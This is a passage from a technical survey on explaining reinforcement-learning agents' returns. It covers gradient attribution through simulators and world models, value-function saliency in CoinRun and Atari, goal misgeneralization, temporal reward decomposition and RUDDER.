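That conclusion is about training, and it seems unsafe to extend it to explanations. A robot makes thousands of contacts while learning to walk, and an error at one of them may hardly affect what it learns. But in a single episode, one threshold can decide the entire return, and if the gradient misses that threshold, the explanation leaves out the cause it was meant to identify.

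### When the exact gradient is too local

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until they are as large as the system allows. The tent map is a simple example:

$$x(t+1) = 1 - |1 - 2x(t)|, \qquad 0 \le x(t) \le 1.$$

Each step has a slope of 2 or −2, so after ten steps the slope is 1,024 or −1,024. Plotted against the starting value, the final value zigzags in 1,024 straight pieces, each less than a thousandth of a unit wide. The derivative is exact within a piece, but its sign flips on the next one. An attribution score based on it would measure the effect of a tiny change in the starting value but wouldn't predict the effect of a larger one.

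The average objective of a chaotic system can still be smooth. Metz and colleagues found a smooth curve when they averaged the training objective for Ant over many random draws, but the variance of the gradients grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging reduces noise only in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so the number of samples needed to keep the noise down also grows exponentially. Suh and colleagues saw a similar effect in a double pendulum, which is also chaotic. As the horizon grew, the exact derivatives became noisier than the estimates based on returns.

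Metz and colleagues then trained Ant policies with gradients from 400 simulated steps. Despite an extensive search over settings, the full gradient never produced a useful policy. Clipping the gradient, which limits its size, didn't help either. Clipping that scales down the whole gradient wouldn't improve attribution, because the features' relative scores would stay the same.

Long horizons don't always have this effect. Metz and colleagues point out that simulations often behave well in restricted regions, such as a rigid body moving without contacts, and a policy that keeps correcting its errors makes the closed loop less sensitive. Before using a long-horizon gradient as an explanation, one can test it by making a change of realistic size and comparing the result with the gradient's prediction. This test requires an environment that can be rerun from the same state with the same random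 draws.

### Errors in a learned world model

When no differentiable simulator is available, researchers can train a network to predict the next state and differentiate that instead. Such a world model feeds each prediction back in as the input to the next, so its mistakes accumulate. If the model adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ per step, and each step multiplies existing errors by at most $L$, the error after $H$ steps is at most

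$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + \cdots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth and credits it to work from 2018. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 50 steps, the bound is about 2.1 for $L = 1.05$ but only 0.025 for $L = 0.6$. These are worst cases. Of the four models that *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested, one had low error at first that later grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three grew much less. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) normalises the model's hidden features to limit how far predictions can drift, which makes the bound grow linearly. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several remedies help but none eliminates the problem.

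Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate derivatives. An error of $0.001\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds a thousandth, but its derivative ranges between −1 and 1. Even a small, steady error in the derivative compounds over many steps. If the true derivative at each step is 1.05 and the model's is 1.06, the computed sensitivity after 50 steps is 18.4 instead of 11.5.

Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, tested models that predict from images. They took states far from the goal and changed them slightly along the gradient, and the model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal in a single step without doing anything. Gradient-based attribution also uses derivatives with respect to the state, so features with high scores in such a model may be ones that cause false predictions rather than ones that affect the real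 outcome.

Psenka and colleagues built a planner that leaves out these state gradients and uses only the gradients for actions, except in occasional short bursts when it uses the full gradient. On a 40-step task of pushing a T-shaped block, it succeeded in 59.0 per cent of trials, compared with 46.6 per cent when state gradients stayed in and 1.6 per cent without the bursts. At 80 steps, the planner succeeded in 10.4 per cent of trials, ordinary gradient planning in 6.4 per cent and a search method without gradients in 2.8 per cent, so gradients aren't the only thing that makes long plans hard. All these figures measure success inside the learned model, not in the real task.

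*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) compared a world model with the simulator it had learned from. Gradient-based planning pushed the actions towards places where the two disagreed, whereas the search method showed almost no such gap. The paper suggests this is partly because nothing in a world model's training encourages smooth gradients.

A model can also respond too little to actions. In *ActSWM*, Gan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a model of Minecraft either the player's recorded actions or zeros. Giving the model more context and training it over several steps brought its forecasts closer to the real future, but the forecasts were nearly identical for both inputs. The model had learned to continue the scene without using the actions. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trace a similar failure to training data from experts. In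 the block-pushing task, an expert far from the block always moves towards it, so a model can predict what comes next without learning what any other movement would do.

Neither group computed attribution scores, but a derivative through such a model would give an action a score near 0 even if that action had decided the outcome. Before using a world model for attribution, researchers should therefore test whether its forecasts respond correctly to changed actions, as well as whether they match recorded episodes.

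### Shorter paths through a transformer

Transformers connect distant parts of a sequence directly, so they might seem to offer a way around long products. Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?*, showed that the usual design doesn't deliver this benefit. A typical transformer world model predicts each state from all previous states and actions,

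$$\hat s_{t+1} = h(\hat s_1, \ldots, \hat s_t, a_1, \ldots, a_t).$$

A direct path connects an early action to a late state, but other paths run through every predicted state in between. Ma and colleagues call these circuitous gradient paths. They proved that the gradient can grow exponentially even if the transformer's own derivatives are bounded at every step.

Their alternative leaves the intermediate states out of the input:

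$$\hat s_{t+1} = g(s_1, a_1, \ldots, a_t).$$

The gradient's growth then depends on the network inside $g$. The table gives worst-case bounds on it for a horizon of $H$ steps, where $L_s$ limits the model's derivative with respect to any one state and $\eta$ depends on the recurrent network's weights.

| World model | Input | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | All previous states and actions | $L_s^H$ |
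| Recurrent network | First state and actions | $\eta^H$ |
| One layer of self-attention | First state and actions | $H^3$ |

Doubling the horizon multiplies the last bound by 8 but squares an exponential one. These are upper limits, so the gradient may grow more slowly in a given task.

In a double pendulum, the true gradient and the usual transformer's gradient exploded, while the action-only transformer's remained stable. In another test, a block bounced off a wall. The bounce abruptly changes the block's motion, but the block's final position still depends smoothly on the first push. Only the action-only model predicted the final reward accurately. On eight longer control tasks, the other world models performed poorly beyond 100 steps, while the action-only transformer still worked.

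The model's gradient is smoother than the real one, which helps with training but is a drawback for explanation, because the gradient describes a simplified pendulum that doesn't behave chaotically. The action-only model also can't score states in the middle of an episode, because it doesn't take them as inputs. It can score the first state and each action, with the other actions held fixed.

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) found a related benefit of shorter paths in models that predict in words. Models that didn't feed their predicted states back in as input were more accurate over long horizons than otherwise matched models that did. When the researchers planted a false fact, the recursive models carried it into later predictions.

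### What truncation and smoothing cost an explanation

The standard remedy for an exploding product is truncation, which stops the gradient after a set number of steps. In Metz and colleagues' Ant experiment, only a narrow range of truncation lengths produced a policy that could walk. With shorter lengths the robot typically learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet, and with long ones it learned nothing.

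Xu and colleagues made truncation practical with short-horizon actor-critic, which usually cuts an episode into windows of 32 steps. A learned value function estimates the rewards after each window, and without this estimate, the method failed to learn a reasonable policy. They compared windows of 4 to 128 steps on Ant and got the best results with 16 or 32. On a humanoid with 152 simulated muscles, the method matched the reward of PPO, a widely used algorithm, in less than a seventeenth of the time. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) still uses this design.

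When a truncated gradient is used as an explanation, everything before the cut gets a score of 0. With a 16-step window, the key in the corridor would get no credit for a reward 20 steps later. With fixed windows, the scores also depend on where the researcher happens to place the boundaries. If one window ends at step 31 and the next runs through step 63, an action at step 31 gets no credit for a reward at step 33, but an action at step 32 can get credit for a reward at step 63.

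A gentler option is to weaken the gradient a little at each step, as Li and colleagues did with the direct link between physical states. Changes that passed through the policy's observations kept their full strength. If the two routes partly cancel, weakening one of them changes more than the size of the result. In the one-number system, a factor of 0.8 on the direct link turns $1.1 - 0.5 = 0.6$ into $0.88 - 0.5 = 0.38$. These are the sensitivities that different shortcuts would give:

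| Gradient used | After 3 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.216 | $8 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Truncated before it reaches the start | 0 | 0 |
| Direct links multiplied by 0.8 | 0.055 | $1 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| Direct links removed | −0.125 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Policy's reactions removed | 1.331 | 117 |

Removing the direct links reverses the gradient's sign after three steps, and removing the policy's reactions makes a vanishing gradient explode. Something similar may have happened when Li and colleagues trained a model of ship movements. The two versions without closed-loop credit through memory had 243 numerical failures, such as gradients too large to store, compared with 13 for the two that kept it. Li and colleagues suspect that removing this credit left terms that no longer offset each other. Stopping the gradient at every observation caused no failures, so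 removing more of the gradient doesn't always make training less stable.

Smoothing has a different drawback. It replaces the return with an average over noise, or the real contacts with softer ones, so the attribution describes a slightly different environment. For an agent holding the key at the corridor door, the slope is 0.48 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but 0.000015 when the standard deviation is 0.1. More noise produces a gradient that reflects the key's effect, but it also makes that effect smaller. Removing the key lowers the expected reward by 0.68 with the larger noise and by almost exactly 1 with the smaller. A smoothed score should therefore be reported with the type and amount of noise used.

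Training results don't reliably show which of these shortcuts are safe to use in an explanation. In Li and colleagues' experiments, stopping gradients at every observation greatly increased the drones' tracking errors. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) changed one line of code in short-horizon actor-critic to stop the same gradients, and the policies performed about as well as before. The two studies used different tasks and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. But the second result shows that a policy can learn well from a gradient that leaves out the policy's own reactions, even though leaving them out can badly distort an explanation.

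## Differentiating a learned forecast of the return

Short-horizon actor-critic cuts the chain of Jacobians after about 32 steps and uses a learned value function to estimate the return from all later steps. Attribution can use the same kind of value function without simulating any steps, by differentiating it at the state in question.

The most common kind of training moves $\hat V(s_t)$ towards the reward that followed plus $\gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$. Over many episodes, the effect of a late reward spreads backward through the estimates, one step at a time, until the estimate for an early state includes it. A single backward pass through $\hat V$ then gives $\partial \hat V(s)/\partial s_i$ for every feature, and it takes the same amount of computation whether the reward is three steps away or three hundred. The calculation contains no derivative of the environment, so it works even when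 the reward is all-or-nothing, as with a door that either gives a reward or doesn't.

In the one-number system with the policy $u = -0.5x$ and a single reward of $-x^2$ after the third step, the exact value function is $V(x) = -(0.216x)^2$. Its derivative at $x = 1$ is −0.093, the same figure that came from multiplying three Jacobians. Differentiating a learned $\hat V$ gives this answer only if its slope is right, but training fits its values rather than its slopes. For a feature that is either on or off, such as "holds key", the task doesn't define a slope. Integrated gradients are safer here because, on a path from "no key" to "key", they add up to the difference between the two forecasts, regardless of the network's outputs in between. That difference is 1 if both forecasts are accurate.

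### V, Q and the difference between two actions

When we differentiate $Q(s,a)$ with respect to the state, the first action stays fixed and the later actions change with the state. In the one-number system, this gradient is −0.171. It is −0.093 for $V$, where the first action changes too, and −0.575 when all three actions stay fixed.

Neither $V$ nor a single Q-value explains a choice. Suppose the agent in the corridor can walk along the left wall, walk along the right wall or sit down for good, and that it always walks on. These are the exact values without discounting:

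| Quantity | With key | Without key | Effect of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $Q$ of walking on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $Q$ of walking on the right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $Q$ of left minus $Q$ of right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $Q$ of left minus $Q$ of sitting down | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of walking on | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The key raises both walking values equally, so it can't matter to the choice between left and right. Subtracting one Q-value from the other removes this shared part and leaves only the difference in advantage:

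$$\nabla_s\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\big] = \nabla_s\big[A(s,a) - A(s,b)\big].$$

The Q-based causal score of Wang, Meng and colleagues omits this subtraction, so it can be high for features that don't affect the decision.

The difference between two Q-values also has limits. In the comparison with sitting down, the key raises the difference from 0 to 1, yet the agent walks on either way. The difference measures how much the choice between two actions matters, and a feature can increase it without changing which action is better.

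In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built a Q-network with separate output streams for the state value and the advantages, and computed saliency maps from the Jacobian of each. In the driving game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly blank on an open road but lit up when a car was immediately ahead. This is the pattern one would hope for, but the evidence is two moments from one game.

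Maps like these depend on how the network divides $Q$ between its streams. Any amount can move from one stream to the other without changing $Q$, so the network needs a rule, and theirs subtracts the average advantage:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big).$$

The value stream then equals the plain average of the Q-values, including those of actions the agent would never take. In the corridor with the key, it would be 2/3 instead of 1. As with logits, the raw advantages are still not unique, because adding the same function of the state to all of them changes no Q-value. An advantage map should therefore use the advantages after the subtraction, or the difference between two of them.

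### What a CoinRun agent's forecast depends on

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a value function in much more detail. Their agent plays CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. The coin gives the only reward, so the value function estimates the probability of finishing the level, discounted by 0.999 per step.

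They attributed this forecast to a hidden layer rather than to pixels. If $h(x)$ is the layer's activations for frame $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network, then $\hat V(x) = F(h(x))$, and the scores are

$$h(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha\, h(x)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

These scores are integrated gradients with a baseline of zero activation, and they sum to $\hat V(x) - F(0)$. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten points. They then compressed the layer's 32 channels into a few features and labelled each one by looking at the frames that activated it most. Coins usually had positive scores, and enemies and buzzsaws had negative ones. The same formula works for the policy's outputs, but most of their analysis concerns the value function.

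The scores also exposed mistakes in the forecast. It once rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. Both attributions correctly explained the forecast, but there was no extra coin or buzzsaw to affect the outcome, and neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

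To check their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If $v$ is the direction in the hidden layer that represents buzzsaws, multiplying the next layer's weights by $I - vv^\top/\lVert v\rVert^2$ removes that direction and leaves the rest alone. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage that the agent failed, according to what it hit:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
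|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit caused the expected failures and few others. The rise in the third row is probably because enemies can turn round. These results are much stronger evidence than a saliency map because they measure completed levels. They also show that features found by attributing the forecast can guide behaviour, which the attribution alone couldn't establish. The policy had access to these features because it shares every layer but the last with the value function, and it would not have had that access if the two were separate networks.

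The buzzsaw edit did only about 39 per cent as much damage as making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws. An attribution method that reports only a few main features can miss these.

Some scores had the wrong sign. A buzzsaw could get a positive score in one position and a negative score in the position next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated features cause this. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If reaching the end should raise the forecast by 2 per cent, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same forecast in every normal level, but the wall's score is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

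With less variety in training, the forecast depended mainly on correlates of success. An agent trained on only 100 levels finished nearly all of them but only 62 to 64 per cent of new ones. Its forecast rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and relied on irrelevant background objects. Those objects did predict success in the 100 training levels, but removing them from the game would presumably not have affected the coin.

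### Moving the coin

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always next to the end wall, so a positive attribution score for the coin can't show that the agent is pursuing it. To separate the coin from the wall, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on ordinary levels and then placed the coin at random (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

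They also compared the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The forecast was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In gradient maps of the same value function, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Comparing images with and without the coin showed whether it affected the forecast, which the maps alone would have left unclear.

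To test whether the agent was aiming for the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The forecast peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed its forecast would have stopped there. But the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to predict reward at the wall, so even an accurate attribution of the forecast could not have revealed what the policy would do.

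More varied training helps at least the policy. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Neither experiment tested whether the forecast also improved.

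### Splitting the forecast by time step

A value function also doesn't show when the predicted reward will arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can collect either four coins worth 1 point each, one after another, or a single treasure worth 4 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are close, at 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the treasure, even though the rewards arrive at different times.

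Temporal policy decomposition, which Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, introduced, recovers the timetable. It defines $O_h(s,a)$ as the expected outcome $h$ steps after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. If the outcome is the reward, then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_h(s,a).$$

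The outcome can also be an event, scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. $O_h$ is then the probability of the event at that step.

The algorithm learns running totals first. Let $F_h(s,a)$ be the discounted sum of outcomes from step 0 to step $h$. After each observed transition to a state $s'$ with outcome $o$, the algorithm moves $F_h(s,a)$ towards

$$o + \gamma\, F_{h-1}(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'),$$

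where $F_{-1} = 0$. Subtracting neighbouring totals gives the individual steps, $O_h = (F_h - F_{h-1})/\gamma^h$. For the agent with the key and ten steps left to walk, the totals are 0 up to $F_8$ and 1 from $F_9$ onwards, so the whole forecast belongs to the tenth reward. Because $a'$ comes from the policy and not from the recorded data, the method can also learn what would follow an action that the policy wouldn't choose. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the totals converge when the algorithm stores a separate number for every state and action and keeps visiting all of them.

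They tested it on a taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel, with a 10 per cent chance that traffic blocks any move. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a pickup after 4 or 5 steps and a drop-off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it showed refuelling between steps 4 and 12 and a pickup only from step 18. Changing this one feature revealed a change of plan, whereas a single value would only have been somewhat lower.

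The forecasts were accurate on average, with a mean squared error below 0.0006 between the predicted event probabilities and their exact values. However, the largest errors reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it didn't, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable for all actions, but explaining why the policy chose one action over another depends on the forecasts for unchosen actions, where an individual answer can be badly wrong.

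Their method used a table and no gradients. Towers and colleagues used a neural network, so one can differentiate the forecast for each future step separately. The network has one output for each of the next $N$ rewards and one for everything later, and the outputs add up to $Q$. Training moves each output towards the discounted value of the previous output at the next state. Ruggeri and colleagues write that one can't learn the individual steps directly from data collected by another policy, but the network does essentially this. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents this way and got scores close to the originals'. With $N = 25$, for example, the new Breakout agent scored 399 and the old one 387.

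For one Breakout frame, they applied Grad-CAM to the reward expected one step ahead and to the reward expected 40 steps ahead. The ball dominated the first map, while the bricks mattered more than the ball in the second. An ordinary map of $Q$ would mix the two. Because they normalised the maps, the maps show which parts of the frame each forecast depends on, but not how much reward is involved. Strictly speaking, the explanation applies only to the retrained agent.

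Summing expected rewards across steps can also hide an effect. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. Firing raised the expected reward at one step and lowered it by a similar amount soon after, since an agent that waits will probably fire a moment later. Firing brought the reward forward without adding much to it, so the two Q-values would be nearly equal.

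### A forecast made of named features

Another way to explain a value function is to approximate it with a model simple enough to read. Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, did this for Taxi, a standard task in which a taxi collects a passenger on a small grid and delivers them. They described the state with 19 named features and fitted either a linear or a quadratic model to a deep Q-network's values:

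$$\hat V(x) = w^\top x \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat V(x) = x^\top W x.$$

The gradient of the linear model is $w$ in every state, so one list of weights fully explains the model. The quadratic model adds a weight for each pair of features. Kim and colleagues then used the fitted model in training by adding $\gamma \hat V(x') - \hat V(x)$ to each reward. This rewards the agent for intermediate progress without changing which policy is best.

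"Passenger in taxi" had the largest linear weight, averaged over ten runs. That makes sense because the taxi must pick up the passenger before delivery, a necessary step like picking up the key. But the features seem to be on-off indicators for the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination, with exactly one indicator in each group on at a time. Adding 5 to every passenger weight and subtracting 5 from every destination weight would therefore leave all forecasts unchanged. This means the weight for "passenger in taxi" can be compared with those for other passenger locations, but not with those for a destination or a row.

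Kim and colleagues also take high quadratic weights for certain grid positions as a sign that the taxi moves there more often. But the weights describe forecast value rather than behaviour, and a valuable square can be rarely visited. Kim and colleagues don't report how closely either model matches the network's values, so the weights are hard to judge even as an account of the forecast.

The benefit to training was modest. All ten runs with the linear model succeeded, compared with nine with the quadratic model and eight with the ordinary network, and chance could easily produce such a gap. The method worked poorly in the version with the most delayed reward, in which Kim and colleagues removed the small penalty for each move and left only the reward for delivery and the penalty for illegal actions.

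### When a forecast score is also an outcome score

Beechey and colleagues distinguish explaining a forecast from explaining an outcome, and their clearest example is a small version of Mastermind. The agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs, and loses a point for each wrong guess. It first guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue has a large positive outcome score, because the agent would guess worse without it. It also has a large negative forecast score, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas the other possible clue would have left one. Both scores are correct, since the clue helps the agent but also shows that it is in a worse position than it might have been. By the third guess, the agent knows the code, and the same features have high outcome and forecast scores.

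Beechey and colleagues measure the outcome by hiding a feature from the policy. The objection is much weaker if we ask instead what would happen if the feature were different in the world. By definition, $V(s) - V(s')$ is the difference in expected return between an agent that continues from $s$ and one that continues from $s'$. If the forecast is accurate in both states and predicts the return of the policy that will act, its integrated gradients sum to this difference.

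A forecast score can be wrong as an outcome score even if the forecast is accurate in every state the agent has visited. In the earlier example, a lamp lights up whenever the agent takes the key. A forecast that depends only on the lamp and one that depends only on the key are both perfect in every episode, but the first gives the lamp a score of 1 and the second gives it 0. Only training episodes in which the lamp sometimes fails would distinguish them. The coin and the end wall pose the same problem. A forecast score can therefore be trusted as an outcome score to the extent that, during training, the feature varied independently of the features that usually accompany it.

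Even a perfect forecast explains only the expected return. If Ruggeri and colleagues' taxi sets out with 10 units of fuel and runs out after several traffic jams, attributing the forecast at the start can link the risk to the fuel level, but it can't assign anything to jams that hadn't happened yet. Only a predictor that reads the whole episode could give the jams a score.

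## Spreading the final reward over the steps of an episode

After an episode ends, a network can take the whole sequence as input, including chance events such as traffic jams, and learn to predict the return. Dividing that prediction among the steps gives each step a share of the final reward.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) developed this approach to train agents whose rewards arrive late. Other researchers have since used similar predictors only for explanation. In both cases, a network can predict the return correctly from signs of success that did not cause it, so a step may receive a share of the return without having helped cause it.

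### New rewards from changes in the prediction

RUDDER (short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards") trains an LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory can hold information over many steps, on completed episodes. At every step $t$, the network predicts the total return of the episode from everything up to that point. The new reward for the step is the change in this prediction:

$$r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}.$$

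The prediction before the first step counts as 0, so the new rewards add up to the last prediction. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, RUDDER adds the difference as one more reward at the end. Every episode therefore keeps its original return, so every policy keeps its expected return and the optimal policies stay the same. This holds for any division of the return, even an equal or random one, so it isn't evidence that the shares identify the steps that mattered.

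Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a division optimal if the expected sum of the remaining new rewards is 0 after every step, which means that no reward is delayed any more. For a task whose only reward comes at the end, they prove that this requires each new reward to equal, on average, the difference between successive Q-values in the original task:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t\big] = Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

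In the corridor, where the agent takes the key half the time, the Q-value is 0.5 at the start and 1 from the step where the agent takes the key onward. The shares are therefore 0.5 at the start, 0.5 at the pick-up and 0 afterwards. If the agent leaves the key, the shares are 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The 0.5 at the start is the policy's average return, which every episode receives whatever happens in it.

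Because no reward arrives before the end, the earlier Q-value is the average value of the states that could have followed. The share therefore has two parts:

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) + \Big(V^\pi(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(S_t) \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}\big]\Big).$$

The advantage $A^\pi$ measures the effect of the agent's choice, and the part in brackets measures the effect of luck. A taxi that runs into a traffic jam gets a negative share at that step because of bad luck, even if the agent drove perfectly. RUDDER adds the two parts together, so you can't tell from a share alone how much of it came from the agent's choice.

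Even when the shares are optimal, an action that the reward depends on can get a share of 0. Suppose a bell rings in half of all episodes, and the agent picks up the key one step later only if the bell rang. The Q-value rises from 0.5 to 1 when the bell rings and doesn't change at the pick-up, because the pick-up is already certain. The bell's step therefore gets 0.5 and the pick-up gets 0, although the agent would have earned nothing without the key. The shares reflect when the result became predictable under this policy, which can be before the action that produced it.

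### Contributions instead of sensitivities

Earlier researchers had also trained models to predict the return, but then followed the model's gradient to find better actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reject this kind of sensitivity analysis, mainly because it measures the effect of changing an action slightly, which can be tiny even if the action contributed a great deal to the return. They also list other problems, including unstable, vanishing and exploding gradients.

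This is the saturation problem again. A network might predict the return in the corridor as $\sigma(20k - 10)$, where $k$ is 1 if the agent took the key and 0 if it didn't. Taking the key then raises the prediction from almost 0 to almost 1, but the gradient at $k = 1$ is only 0.0009.

Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation also measure contributions, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider both. They prefer differences of predictions because the other two methods use information from later in the episode to score an early step. Say the agent takes the key and then, very rarely, falls into a pit. The return is 1 if it has the key and avoids the pit, so a network could predict $k(1-p)$, where $p$ is 1 if the agent falls. With a baseline of no key and no pit, these are the scores:

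| Episode | Key, integrated gradients | Pit, integrated gradients | Key, differences | Pit, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, no pit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Key, then pit | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

With integrated gradients, the same pick-up in the same state receives a reward of 1 in one episode and 0.5 in another, depending on whether the agent later falls into the pit. This makes the new reward noisy, which is bad for training. Taking differences between consecutive predictions gives the pick-up the same reward in both episodes and assigns the whole loss to the fall. Arjona-Medina and colleagues see this as a way to learn from human players, whose good moves would be rewarded even in games they went on to lose.

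The choice is less clear for explanation. Someone who asks how the key affected the final result of the failed episode might reasonably want an answer that accounts for the pit, but differences give the value of picking up the key as it looked at the time.

Taking differences also cancels errors that successive predictions share. If the network overestimates the return by 0.2 at two successive steps, the change between them is still correct. Successive LSTM predictions rely on the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar. An ordinary network that evaluates each state separately is more likely to err in different directions. If it predicted 1, 0.93 and 1.04 on successive corridor steps, walking would get shares of −0.07 and 0.11 purely from prediction errors.

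### When a later state explains away the cause

In the corridor, the state includes "holds key" at every step, so a network can predict the return perfectly from the last state alone, without remembering the pick-up. The last state then gets all the credit, even though the pick-up earned the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. The table compares this network with one that remembers the pick-up, for an episode in which the agent takes the key.

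| Step | Prediction from the last state only | Share | Prediction from remembered events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pick-up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each step in the corridor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks predict the final return correctly in every episode, so testing their final predictions cannot distinguish them. RUDDER avoids this problem by giving the network the changes between successive states instead of the states themselves. The change in "holds key" is nonzero only at the pick-up, so the network has to store that event to predict the return at the end. Training also includes a smaller penalty for wrong predictions at earlier steps, which encourages the network to recognise important events as soon as they happen.

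The remedy works only if later changes don't repeat the information in earlier ones. On Atari games, the network received both the difference between successive frames and the current frame, which can still show the effects of earlier events. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found explaining away in one of the games, Double Dunk.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, argue that RUDDER emphasizes predicting the return and puts too little emphasis on dividing it among the steps. Their method, Diaster, cuts each episode at a random point and trains a network to score the two pieces so that the scores add up to the return. A step's share is the increase in the score when that step is added to the piece before it. This share can depend on the whole history, so Lin and colleagues average it over the histories that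 lead to the same state.

However, Diaster's condition on the pieces doesn't rule out explaining away. In the corridor, the network could credit the pick-up by giving a score of 1 to every piece that contains it, or credit the door by giving a score of 1 to every piece in which the agent reaches the door with the key. Both solutions meet the condition, because the two scores add up to the return wherever the episode is cut.

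### Learning from the new rewards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks, each designed to be hard for a standard way of handling delayed rewards. In one, an agent can defuse a bomb for a chance of a large reward at the end, but it gets small immediate rewards for running away. In another, the first choice determines the expected reward, and random events then add noise to the total. In the third, only the first two of 20 moves matter. An agent that goes up and then right loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other first two moves earn 50 immediately.

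RUDDER reached 90 per cent of the best possible return sooner than every other method on all three tasks, at every delay tested. The gap seemed to grow exponentially with the delay. These results are strong, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed the tasks to expose the weaknesses of the competing methods.

They then added RUDDER to PPO and trained agents on 52 Atari games, with three runs per game. On average, agents learned faster with RUDDER in 32 games and without it in 20. Final scores were higher with RUDDER in 29 games and without it in 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. The improvement was much clearer in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards. In one of them, Solaris, the final score rose from 616 to 1,827. The table shows the other three, three games in which RUDDER did worse, and what Arjona-Medina and colleagues observed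 in each.

| Game | Final score, PPO | Final score with RUDDER | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 | Reward for steering the ball towards the pins |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | Reward for surfacing to refill oxygen |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | Reward for moving towards the treasure |
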